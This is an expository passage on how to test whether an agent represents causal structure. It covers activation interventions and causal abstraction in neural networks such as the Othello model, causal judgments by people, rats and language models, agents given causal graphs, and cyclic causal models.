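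Suppose a network that forecasts storms from a barometer has learned from weather records to give a storm a probability of 0.656 when the barometer falls and 0.132 otherwise. On a day when the barometer has not fallen, someone overwrites the activations that record the reading to record a fall, and the forecast rises to 0.656. This shows that the recorded reading causes the forecast. The network may still represent the causal relations in the weather correctly, because the intervention on its activations has the same effect as an observation of a falling barometer, and 0.656 is the right forecast after that observation.

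*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) uses Pearl's do-notation for changes to a network's internal state, and treats the causal role of an internal structure and its meaning as separate questions. To test for a causal model of the weather, a researcher needs a network that simulates the weather, not one that only draws inferences from a barometer reading. If the network generates both the needle's position and the storm from a record of the pressure, overwriting the record of the needle should leave the simulated storm unchanged, just as moving a real needle with a finger doesn't affect the weather.

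### Reading a variable and overwriting it

The researcher first has to find the activations that encode a variable, usually with a probe, a small separate model that learns to predict the variable from the activations. A linear probe uses only weighted sums of the activations. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. To test whether it does, the researcher changes the activations until the probe predicts a different value, lets the rest of the computation run, and compares the result with the cut graph's prediction.

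This edit can fail to test the stability condition in two ways. First, a network may compute the same variable several times, and a later layer may restore the old value from information the researcher did not change. The researcher has then set the value once without replacing the mechanism. Second, the edit may disturb the variable's causes. Earlier layers cannot change, because the computation only runs forwards, but a later layer might revise its record of the pressure to fit the altered needle, just as someone who saw the needle move would infer a change in pressure. To rule this out, the researcher has to read the pressure again after the edit.

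### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a three-step test: propose a causal model, match its variables to parts of the network, and intervene on both. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) developed this into a general theory in *Causal Abstraction*.

Their theory is deterministic, so we use the earlier form of the barometer model, in which all the randomness comes from the background variables. Suppose a network receives three random numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs the needle's position and whether there is a storm. The hypothesis is that it computes the pressure, the needle and the storm in turn, each from its own number, and that a variable is "yes" when its number is below the probability in its table. That probability is 0.3 for low pressure. If the pressure is low, it is 0.9 for the needle and 0.8 for the storm.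 Otherwise, it is 0.1 for each.

An alignment assigns each variable its own group of activations and a rule for translating those activations into the variable's value. The groups cannot overlap, and some activations may belong to none.

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source and stores the activations in one group. They then run it on the base, replace that group's activations with the stored ones, and let the computation finish. They make the same substitution in the hypothesised model and compare the outputs. For example, the base day might have the numbers 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and the source day 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. The hypothesis predicts:

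| Copied from the source day | Pressure | Needle | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not low | Stays up | No |
| Needle | Not low | Falls | No |
| Pressure | Low | Falls | Yes |

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the hypothesised model give the same output. Over many base days, the results should also match the truncated factorisation. Copying in the internal state for a fallen barometer needle should leave the storm rate at 31%, whereas it would raise the rate to 65.6% in a network that followed barometer → pressure → storm.

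The hypothesised model is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention I on the activations that corresponds to some intervention I* on the model,

translation of (the network's state after I) = the model's state after I*

This equation covers every variable, including the causes of the one the researcher changed, but the accuracy score covers only the outputs, as does the score in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods. A network could therefore get a perfect score even if forcing the needle altered its record of the pressure, as long as nothing later in the computation used that record.

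Networks rarely keep each variable in its own activations. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, two activations together store two yes-or-no values, but on axes tilted by 20 degrees, so overwriting either activation disturbs both values. Rotating the axes back makes it possible to swap one value alone before restoring the tilt. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes distributed alignment search, a method that learns the rotation by adjusting it to bring the network's outputs closer to the causal model's.

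Researchers changed the internal states of a network that checks whether two pairs of objects either both match or both differ. The natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), the researchers could not match this algorithm to groups of individual activations until they applied a rotation. The same paper shows that setting a value in the abstract model can require replacing mechanisms in the underlying system. In its example, fixing one variable of a small logic circuit at 0 corresponds to replacing two functions in an equivalent circuit, one with a constant and the other with a function of fewer inputs.

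### The Othello network

The best-known experiment of this kind concerns Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs that they trap between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network saw only lists of moves, never a board, and learned to predict legal next moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It had not just memorised games, because a network trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

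Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than linear probes trained on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

To test whether the network used this board, the researchers adjusted the network's activations until the probe's reading of one chosen square changed. They did this in 1,000 positions where the altered board could arise in legal play and 1,000 where it could not. If the altered board had N legal moves, they compared those moves with the network's top N predictions, counting as errors both the illegal moves among the predictions and the legal moves missing from them. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on the possible boards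 and from 2.59 to 0.06 on the impossible ones. The result on the impossible boards is especially relevant to the stability condition, because an intervention can produce combinations of values that never arise on their own.

A single overwrite was not enough. In an example Li and colleagues describe, the layer after the edit restored the disc to its original colour. They therefore repeated the edit in five successive layers up to the last, which comes close to replacing the disc's mechanism, though only for one prediction. The upstream variables are the earlier moves, which stayed fixed as part of the input. The other discs should also have stayed unchanged. Li and colleagues displayed the board they decoded with probes at each layer, but they based their score only on legal moves. Since legal moves depend on many discs, the low error rate suggests that most of the board was undisturbed.

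Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description of the same network, in which it records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Because the players alternate, converting ownership into colour requires combining it with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with 75% for those for colour.

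Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc left an average of 0.02 errors. As in the earlier experiment, the researchers held the new value through successive layers and scored only the predicted moves.

They also found that the board does not fully explain the network's behaviour. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes reached the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board correctly. Editing the board still worked in these late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network may use both the board and a shortcut that bypasses it. If so, its computation contains arrows missing from the simple graph moves → board → legal moves.

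### Mazes, stories and hidden reasoning

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) applied such edits to networks that solve mazes. It identified features in a network's activations that represent connections between positions in the maze. Switching a feature on to add a connection consistently worked better than setting it to zero to remove one. One possible explanation is that the network also stores the connection elsewhere, so zeroing one feature leaves another record intact. The difference matters because the stability condition applies to every value to which a variable can be set.

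*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) uses interchange interventions, which also set values, to test a proposed causal model of how a language model tracks what the characters in a story believe. The test succeeds if the language model and the proposed model give the same output. Matching outputs do not by themselves show that the upstream variables stayed the same.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies models that carry out intermediate reasoning steps in their activations instead of in words. In one task, the model receives three inputs and must update a running state after each. The researchers paired problems with the same last input but different states before it, and therefore different answers. They then copied the activations at a single position from one problem to the other. Copying at the position before the first reasoning step made the model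 switch to the other problem's answer in 90.1% of cases. The rate was 71.5% at the second step and 0.5% at the fifth, presumably because the model had already used the state by then.

This experiment also set a value without replacing a mechanism. Because it copied all the activations at a position, it may have carried over records of the earlier inputs along with the state they produced. It shows that something at that position determines the answer, but it does not separate the state from the inputs that caused it.

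World models that simulate many steps ahead allow a more demanding test. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires that an edit change the intended information without corrupting the rest, and that the simulation then follow the intended course on its own. The results must also differ from those of no edit, a random edit and an edit to the wrong target. *Compact but Moving* (2026) examines whether a small correction stays effective as the model continues to run.

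In such a model, each variable has a separate copy for each time step. A single edit sets today's value and should leave unchanged the rule that determines tomorrow's. If someone pushes the needle down today, the simulated needle should follow the pressure again tomorrow. An edit that kept the needle down permanently would be a different intervention, because it would replace the needle's mechanism on every later day as well.

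### A network that predicts orbits

For a different kind of test, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on simulated planetary orbits from 10 million solar systems (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*). It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipses and also gives the force for other masses and distances, so it supports predictions about interventions that can't be made from the shape of an undisturbed orbit.

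Vafa and colleagues tested which kind of knowledge the network had by training it further on small sets of examples from new tasks and looking at how it generalised. They call this an inductive bias probe, though it does not read activations. A network that had learned the Newtonian state of a solar system, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, should generalise in similar ways from similar states, but this network often did not. When they trained it on 1% of the true gravitational forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

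They then trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a planet's mass. When a model received the true state as its input, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

This study does not test the stability condition, because it neither set an internal value nor replaced a mechanism. Further training also changes the network, and a network might contain a variable that it does not use on a new task. The results are still good evidence that this network predicted accurately without having learned a general law of force.

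Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. It learned this too roughly to compute gravity, which depends on accurate distances. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. With a long record of past positions, their network fitted ellipses. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, which are all Newton's equations require, it developed representations of the force. One could test the stability condition on such a network by overwriting the represented force and checking whether the planet's predicted next position changes as Newton's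 law requires.

Vafa and colleagues also studied Othello. When they trained networks to output the board, the networks often predicted a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the true one. So when a network predicts the correct legal moves after an edit, as in the earlier experiments, this is weaker evidence than it seems that the edit left the other discs in place.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

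Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map between activations and variables to be so simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit the test is nearly empty. If the map can be any reversible function, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

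- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with all finite texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough activations, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are mostly mild. They prove that, ignoring rounding, the second holds with probability 1 at the start of training for transformers, the usual design for language models. The third can fail in theory when a model has a very large vocabulary, but it seems to hold in practice.

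The result holds because the map can compute the algorithm itself. No two inputs share the same activations, so the map can recover the input from the activations and compute the value of each of the algorithm's variables. After a swap, it can return activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires, because the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

An algorithm could give the correct output on every undisturbed day but reverse the storm value whenever someone changes the needle. If the assumptions hold, one map matches the weather network perfectly to this algorithm, and another matches it perfectly to the true graph. An unrestricted map therefore lets the researcher fit any result to any hypothesis, as the circular reading of actions does.

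A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train such maps. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched even untrained language models with random parameters. Sutter and colleagues also matched it to two small trained models that could not do the task, although the theorem assumes that the network can.

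On the task with two pairs of objects, a non-linear map reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network. With linear maps, the match was much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept each variable. With non-linear maps, this pattern disappeared because the match was almost perfect at every layer. One proposed algorithm, which copies the first object before doing anything else, stayed near 50% with every map, probably because even the non-linear map was not powerful enough.

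### Restricting the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. In the sentence-completion task, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after the model had finished training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's ability at the task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) restricts the maps further, to linear maps that cannot amplify their input.

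Researchers who use only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes in a more complicated way. Some small networks trained to repeat a series of symbols, for example, store each symbol's identity in the direction of their activations and its position in the magnitude. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported in 2025 that nobody had found a variable encoded non-linearly in a large pretrained language model, but that may partly be because most researchers look for linear ones. With linear maps, the result also depends on which variables researchers choose to look for. Anyone who used linear probes to look for black and white discs in the Othello network would have concluded that it had no accurate representation of the board.

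Another remedy is to test the map on interventions that were not used to train it. These have to differ in kind from the training interventions. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing in the sentence task, the non-linear map had low accuracy. But the same sort of map did well on new sentences with familiar names, even for untrained networks.

One way to make the test changes differ from the training changes is to train on changes to one variable at a time and then test changes to two at once, as *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* does. With the weather network, a researcher could copy low pressure from one day and a raised needle from another. The needle should then stay up every time, and storms should come on 80% of days. Tests like this need more data, and a failure is hard to interpret because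 the network might contain the variables even if the map has not learned to find them.

Linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Someone adds an activation that records the subject's gender, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and connects it to nothing. Another activation controls the verb and is −0.5 for singular subjects and +0.5 for plural ones. The two activations are then (−1, −0.5) for "man" and (1, −0.5) for "woman".

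Suppose the map treats the diagonal between these two activations as a single variable. Copying its value from "woman" to "man" adds 1 to both activations and gives (0, 0.5). The verb changes from "is" to "are", so gender appears to control the verb, although the model never uses gender. Similarly, a map could join an unused record of the barometer to a direction that controls the storm, and the network would seem to contain an arrow from the barometer to the storm.

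Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They found parasite features in models trained on verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that passing the interchange test is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful to the model. In the imagined case, changing the gender activation alone would expose the false match, because the verb would stay the same. A false match is harder to expose in a trained network, where a direction that records gender may itself have some influence on the output.

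## Testing by the answers of people, animals and language models

If a subject can answer questions, an experimenter can ask for its probabilities instead of inferring them from bets or looking for them in a network's activations. The two conditions then predict patterns in the answers.

The factorisation condition implies screening off. Someone who believes that pressure causes both the barometer reading and the storm, and who knows the pressure, should therefore give a storm the same probability whatever the barometer shows. An experimenter can test this by checking whether the person's answers are equal, without knowing what the probability should be.

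Another pattern, explaining away, can occur at a collider, as in the earlier university admissions example. Suppose a child pushes the barometer's needle down on one day in ten, whatever the weather. An observer who sees that the needle is down should then give these probabilities:

| What else the observer knows | Probability that the pressure is low |
|---|---|
| The child did not push the needle | 0.79 |
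| Nothing | 0.67 |
| The child pushed the needle | 0.30 |

Learning of one cause lowers the probability of the other. The graph alone does not guarantee this. When the causes are independent, explaining away occurs exactly when

P(effect | both causes) × P(effect | neither) < P(effect | first only) × P(effect | second only)

For the needle, the inequality is 1 × 0.1 < 0.9 × 1. It can fail for a machine that rarely starts unless two switches are both on. In that case, seeing the machine run with one switch on makes it more likely that the other is on too.

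Under the stability condition, the probability of low pressure should return to its usual 0.3 once somebody has forced the needle, as in the last row of the table.

### Screening off in people

Psychologists usually teach people an invented causal system and then ask for ratings from 0 to 100. *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) describes a study in which students learned that low interest rates cause both small trade deficits and high retirement savings. They then judged how likely small deficits were in economies with low interest rates. Savings should have made no difference, but the students gave higher ratings when savings were high.

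More than a dozen studies have found violations of this kind. People make the same mistake with chains, and in colliders they treat independent causes as if they tended to occur together. Benjamin Rottman and Reid Hastie noted in a 2014 review that people also explain away too little.

To find out when the errors occur, Rehder taught 112 students about four variables. The first caused two middle variables, and each of those caused the fourth. For half the students, every cause made its effect more likely. For the rest, one of the middle variables made the fourth less likely. In both versions, the two middle variables were independent once the first was known. On average, the first group's rating for one middle variable was 9.6 points higher when the other was present than when it was absent. In the second group, the difference was 2.5 points and not statistically significant.

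Rehder had predicted this from a theory called the mutation sampler. According to this theory, people estimate probabilities by imagining a short series of possible states of the system, starting from states that seem typical. If every cause promotes its effect, the typical states have all the variables present or all of them absent. A long enough series would correct for the starting point, but a short one includes too many of these states, which makes the variables seem correlated. When one link is preventive, no state agrees with all four links, so people have no typical state to start from.

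If the errors arise because people imagine only a short series of states, people in a hurry should presumably make bigger errors. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* reports clear violations of screening off, but their size did not change significantly with the deadline. This result counts somewhat against the theory, although people might stop imagining states early even when they have plenty of time.

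The same person's ratings also vary. *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments* reports an experiment in which people answered four versions of each question. For one group of questions, the correct answer was 0.8 whether the other effect was present, absent or unknown. Rehder notes that people may give different answers to logically equivalent questions, as they would if each answer came from a new random series. A single pair of unequal ratings is therefore poor evidence of a violation.

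### Hidden variables in people's own graphs

People whose answers violate the experimenter's graph may still be following a graph of their own. Suppose someone believes that the air is damp on half of all low-pressure days. On damp days, the needle always falls and a storm has probability 0.95. On dry days, the needle falls with probability 0.8 and a storm has probability 0.65. Overall, the needle still falls on 90% of low-pressure days and storms still come on 80%. But damp air is more likely when the needle has fallen, so on a low-pressure day this person gives a storm a probability of 0.82 if the needle has fallen and 0.65 if it has not. Those answers violate screening off in the three-variable graph but are correct for a graph that includes dampness.

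Rehder's experiment is difficult to explain with a hidden factor. A hidden factor that influenced both middle variables would make them dependent regardless of how they affected the fourth variable, but changing one of their links to the fourth removed most of the violation. The defender would have to argue that hearing about a preventive link also changes people's beliefs about hidden factors. However, the evidence that the violation disappeared completely is modest, because each of the two preventive versions had only about 28 students.

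If we can add hidden variables freely, some larger graph will fit any set of ratings, so no ratings can count against the factorisation condition. We could test the hidden-dampness explanation by asking the person who believes in damp air how likely a storm is on a low-pressure day if someone forced the needle. They should answer 0.8, whichever way the needle was forced. If the needle's position still affected the answer, hidden dampness could not be the reason.

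### Seeing and doing

People do better on questions about interventions. In *Seeing Versus Doing*, Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005) ran four experiments in which people learned about a causal system only by observing it. The participants then predicted what would follow if an event had merely been observed, and what would follow if someone had caused it. Their predictions differed between the two cases and reflected the structure of the causal model and the strength of its links.

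Nobody in these experiments had practised the interventions, so people must have predicted the results from what they had observed and what they believed about the causal structure. Rehder's summary of the wider literature, which includes work by Steven Sloman and David Lagnado, similarly says that people know that intervening on a variable affects its effects but not its causes.

The two sets of results are compatible. Someone can realise that a forced needle carries no information about the weather and still give an ordinary reading too much weight when they already know the pressure. Their answers would reflect the removal of the arrow into the needle, but their probabilities would not factorise exactly over the graph.

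### Rats that cause a tone

Experimenters cannot ask animals for ratings, but they can measure signs of expectation. Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann (2006), in *Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats*, counted how often rats poked their noses into a feeder that sometimes delivered sugar water. For six days, the rats experienced three pairings, each four times a day: a light followed by a tone, the light followed by sugar water, and a noise together with sugar water. (For some rats, a click replaced the light, and the tone and noise swapped roles.)

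The researchers then put a lever in each chamber for the first time. When one rat pressed its lever, the tone sounded in its own chamber and in a neighbour's, so both rats heard the same tones but only one caused them. If the rats had learned tone ← light → food, a tone they merely heard would be evidence of the light and therefore of food, but a tone they caused would not. The rats could instead regard the noise as a direct cause of food, in which case it should predict food whoever produced it.

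The results from 23 rats fitted these predictions. Rats that caused the tone poked their noses into the feeder less than rats that only heard it, while causing the noise made no detectable difference. The evidence that the tone and the noise differed in this way was borderline (p = 0.05).

In a second experiment, some of the rats learned the chain tone → light → food instead, so causing the tone should lead to food. Causing the tone reduced nose-poking only in the rats with common-cause training, again as predicted, but this pattern appeared only 10 to 20 seconds after the tone ended. *Causal reasoning in rats* (2006) concludes that causal Bayesian networks could explain the rats' behaviour, whereas the associative theories of the time could not.

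Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, proposed a simpler explanation, response competition, in which a rat that has just pressed a lever is busy with the lever and has less opportunity to visit the feeder. Blaisdell and colleagues had already considered this and gave two replies. The stronger one is that rats that caused the noise also had to press the lever first, yet they poked their noses into the feeder as often as rats that only heard it. The other is that rats in the two tone conditions pressed the lever about equally often, 21 and 19 times on average, but this does not answer the objection, because only the rats that caused the tone were necessarily at the lever when it began.

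*Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems* (Bowers and Timberlake, 2018) reports that Dwyer and colleagues found differences in the comparison conditions too, which weakens that reply. It also describes an associative model in which rats link the lever press itself to the absence of food, and so check the feeder less after pressing, without reasoning about what caused the tone.

Bowers and Timberlake repeated the main test with 20 rats and recorded their behaviour continuously. During a ten-second tone, rats that had caused it spent about 1.3 seconds less at the feeder than rats that had not. But in the ten seconds before the tone, the rats that caused it had spent about 1.2 seconds more there than the others. A lower expectation of food after hearing the tone can't explain the earlier difference. Response competition didn't fit well either, since one version of that explanation required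 that pressing the lever delay a rat's visit to the nearby feeder by 14 seconds.

Their own explanation is that checking the feeder and grabbing the lever are successive steps in a rat's search for food, so a rat that has just grabbed the lever has recently finished checking the feeder. In support of this, rats whose levers did nothing also checked the feeder more before touching the lever and less just afterwards.

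The results also conflict with the graph that the causal explanation assumes, tone ← light → food. The light was off during the test, and in this graph, knowing that the light is off screens the tone off from food, so both groups should have ignored the tone. Bowers and Timberlake suggest a different graph, in which an unseen common cause produces the light, the tone and the food. The rats would not know whether this cause was present, so the tone could still be informative.

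The training does not fit the original graph either. In the first experiment, half the lights came before a tone and half before food, but none came before both. If the tone and food were independent given the light, about a quarter of the lights would have come before both. A rat that learned these frequencies exactly would conclude that a tone after the light ruled out food. The rats' behaviour agrees with one prediction of the stability condition, but it is weak evidence that they had learned this causal model.

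### Language models and the same questions

In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave language models eleven questions that 48 students had answered in an earlier psychology study. In one version, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. A typical question gives the state of two of these variables and asks how likely the third is, on a scale from 0 to 100.

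They compared four models' answers with the students', and fitted a causal model of the collider to each set of answers:

| | Correlation with the students | Correlation with fitted causal model | Explaining away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | – | 0.78 | Weak |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.88 | Strong |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.63 | 0.89 | Moderate |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | None |
| Gemini Pro | 0.37 | 0.67 | None |

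GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro treated one cause as evidence for the other even when they should have treated it as evidence against it. They also violated the independence of the causes more than the students did.

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) extended the comparison to more than 20 models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the models treated the causes as independent, and most explained away much more strongly than the students. When the effect was present, the students' rating for one cause was only about 10 points lower if the other cause was present than if it was absent.

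Stronger explaining away is not always better reasoning, because the right amount depends on what else could produce the effect. The 2026 study describes this with a formula:

P(effect | both causes) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes, and b is the probability that something unmentioned produces the effect. If a cause is absent, its factor drops out. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers implied strengths near 1 and b near 0, meaning that either stated cause almost always produces the effect and that other causes almost never do. With those values, if the effect is present and one cause is absent, the other is almost certainly present. The students allowed for weaker causes and for unmentioned ones.

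The 2025 study used a slightly different formula, but if we put the students' average fitted values into it, one cause should become about 18 points less likely when the other is present instead of absent. With GPT-4o's fitted values, the drop should be about 46 points. Much of the gap between the students and GPT-4o may therefore come from different assumptions about the system. The drop in the students' answers was still smaller than 18 points, and unmentioned causes of the effect would not explain why the students treated the two stated causes as correlated.

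Neither assumption is clearly wrong, since the questions did not specify whether to ignore unmentioned causes. The method of answering may also have affected the results. The students used a slider that started at 50, which could have drawn their ratings towards the middle, while the language models produced a number.

### Reasoning or remembered text

Some researchers doubt that correct answers like these show any causal understanding. In a 2023 paper, Moritz Willig and colleagues called language models "causal parrots", which may talk about causes without reasoning about them. A model trained on many articles about cities and social mobility could give plausible answers without using the causal relations in the question.

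The 2025 study found some evidence of this. The students treated the two causes as nearly equal in strength, with fitted values that differed by 0.12 on average. For every language model, the difference was at least 0.45. The questions gave no reason to favour one cause, so the models were probably drawing on what they had learned about economics, weather and society.

In 2026 Dettki and colleagues tested the idea directly by replacing the variable names with random ten-character strings. They also inserted irrelevant sentences in some versions, and asked for answers with and without step-by-step reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in almost the same way under all eight combinations. The answers of smaller and older models changed more. Irrelevant text often weakened their explaining away and made them treat the causes as dependent more often, though still less than the students did. Step-by-step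 reasoning largely restored the original pattern.

The researchers also fitted the causal model to ten of the eleven questions and used it to predict the answer to the remaining one. For several language models, these predictions were at least as accurate as they were for the students. Reproducing separate pieces of remembered text would be unlikely to give such consistent answers, especially about variables with meaningless names.

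A language model could still have learned the general rule for explaining away from textbooks, as people do, but applying it correctly to new variables takes more than remembering an answer. A more important limitation is that each question states the causal graph in words. Good answers therefore show that a language model can reason with a graph it is given, but not that it knows which graph is right for cities or the weather. All eleven questions also concern observations, not the effects of forcing a variable to take a value, so they do not test the stability condition.

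### Agents that receive a causal model

If a language model can reason with a graph it is given, supplying one might help it act. Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, a conference paper released in October 2026, tested this with agents whose tasks involve several connected parts. In a shop with connected payment and delivery systems, for example, an agent may often have seen a shipment follow a payment update and still be wrong about what will happen if it changes the payment itself.

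The CausalCompose method treats each action the agent takes as an intervention on one part and draws an arrow from that part to any other that responds consistently. It combines these arrows with a separate model of each part. Before the agent acts, the system checks that the action's prerequisites are met and predicts its consequences. Afterwards, it compares the prediction with what happened.

Song and Cai compared this with several alternatives, including an agent without a world model and one with a sequence model of past records. Another agent received the true causal graph. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each completed in a simulated household and in two customer-service settings:

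| World model | Household | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Sequence model | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Correlations between parts | 35.1 | 43.9 | 21.9 |
| True causal graph | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| CausalCompose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

CausalCompose did best in all three settings. In two of them, the sequence model did worse than using no world model. More surprisingly, the true graph hardly helped in the household setting, where the difference was 0.7 points, or one task out of 134.

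An agent may have the right graph and fail to use it. In a separate test on the customer-service tasks, highlighting the current goal without changing the graphs raised the success rate from 45% to 75% for agents with the true graph, and from 45% to 60% for agents with a discovered graph. Immediate feedback raised success from 45% to 55%.

Simulations with known causes showed more clearly when the graph matters. As Song and Cai strengthened a hidden influence on both the action and its outcome, the sequence model's mean squared error rose from 0.04 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal structure stayed at 0.04. The causal model's advantage shrank by about half when the observed action became a better indicator of the hidden influence.

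Song and Cai also prove that CausalCompose is unlikely to miss a real arrow if it checks often enough. If there are k real arrows, each check includes the relevant action with probability at least q, and the system detects the response with probability at least r, then the probability of missing any arrow after N checks per arrow is at most k × e^(−Nqr). For five arrows, q = 0.5 and r = 0.8, this upper bound is about 9% after ten checks per arrow.

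But the rule in the proof adds an arrow after a single successful check, and the theorem places no limit on false arrows. If coincidence produced a match in 5% of checks, ten checks would add a given false arrow 40% of the time, and twenty checks 64%. More checks would then add more false arrows to the graph as well as more true ones.

The agent results are also imprecise. Most shop scores are multiples of 1/21, which suggests that many agents attempted only 21 tasks. If so, the gap between CausalCompose and the true graph in the shop is about half a task. Song and Cai advise against treating results without confidence intervals as exact rankings.

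Besides a graph, CausalCompose gives the agent checks, feedback and carefully worded prompts. Leaving out the prompt's "constraint verb" reduced success from 54.3% to 48.6% in the shop and from 38.6% to 27.8% for the airline. Measuring how much the causal content contributes would require an agent with the same checks and prompts but with some of the graph's arrows reversed, and none of the reported comparisons includes one.

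## Systems that no single acyclic graph describes

All the tests so far compare an agent's model with a directed acyclic graph. An agent can fail them because its model is wrong, or because it correctly models a system that no such graph describes.

Suppose two masses slide on a rail between walls at 0 and 3 metres. Identical springs join each mass to the nearer wall and to the other mass. Left alone, they come to rest at 1 and 2, because each mass settles halfway between its neighbours. If someone holds the first mass at 1.5, the second settles at 2.25. If they instead hold the second at 2.25, the first settles at 1.125. Each position affects the other, but a DAG can have an arrow between them in only one direction. An agent that knew the physics would therefore give answers about interventions that fit no DAG over the two positions, so it would fail the stability condition. It could still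 meet the factorisation condition, but only because a complete DAG fits any distribution.

### Feedback that loses its solution

Forré and Mooij use a longer chain of masses and springs as an example of well-behaved feedback, in which the masses have exactly one resting position whichever of them someone holds. Other feedback is less well behaved. Take three variables and three background terms:

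x₁ = x₂ + x₃ + u₁

x₂ = x₁ + u₂

x₃ = −x₁ + u₃

Substituting the last two equations into the first gives x₁ = u₁ + u₂ + u₃, so the system has exactly one solution. If x₃ is instead set to c, the first two equations give x₁ = x₁ + u₂ + c + u₁, which holds only if u₁ + u₂ + c = 0. If the background terms are continuous and independent, that has probability zero, so the altered model has no distribution. The earlier proof that interventions always leave a valid model does not apply here, because it relied on computing each variable after its parents, and every variable in this system is its own ancestor.

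Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016) discuss an almost identical system in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* and point out that a second intervention can restore a solution. In this case, setting x₂ to 1 as well gives x₁ = 1 + c + u₁. They therefore define an intervention as a change to the equations, which is always possible, and ask separately whether the new equations have a solution.

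In later work, Bongers and colleagues require a model to be "simple" so that every hard intervention is well defined. For every subset of the variables, the equations for that subset must have exactly one solution, given the other variables and the background. A hard intervention sets some variables and leaves the equations for the rest, so those remaining equations need exactly one solution. Linear equations meet the requirement if the determinant for each subset is nonzero. In the example, only the subset of x₁ and x₂ fails, because its determinant is 1 − 1 × 1 = 0.

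Weakening the loop solves the problem. If the first equation were x₁ = 0.5x₂ + x₃ + u₁, that determinant would be 0.5, and setting x₃ to c would give x₁ = 2c + 2u₁ + u₂. But Forré and Mooij note that a soft intervention can turn a simple model into one that is not simple. For example, changing the second equation to x₂ = 2x₁ + u₂ would bring the determinant back to zero.

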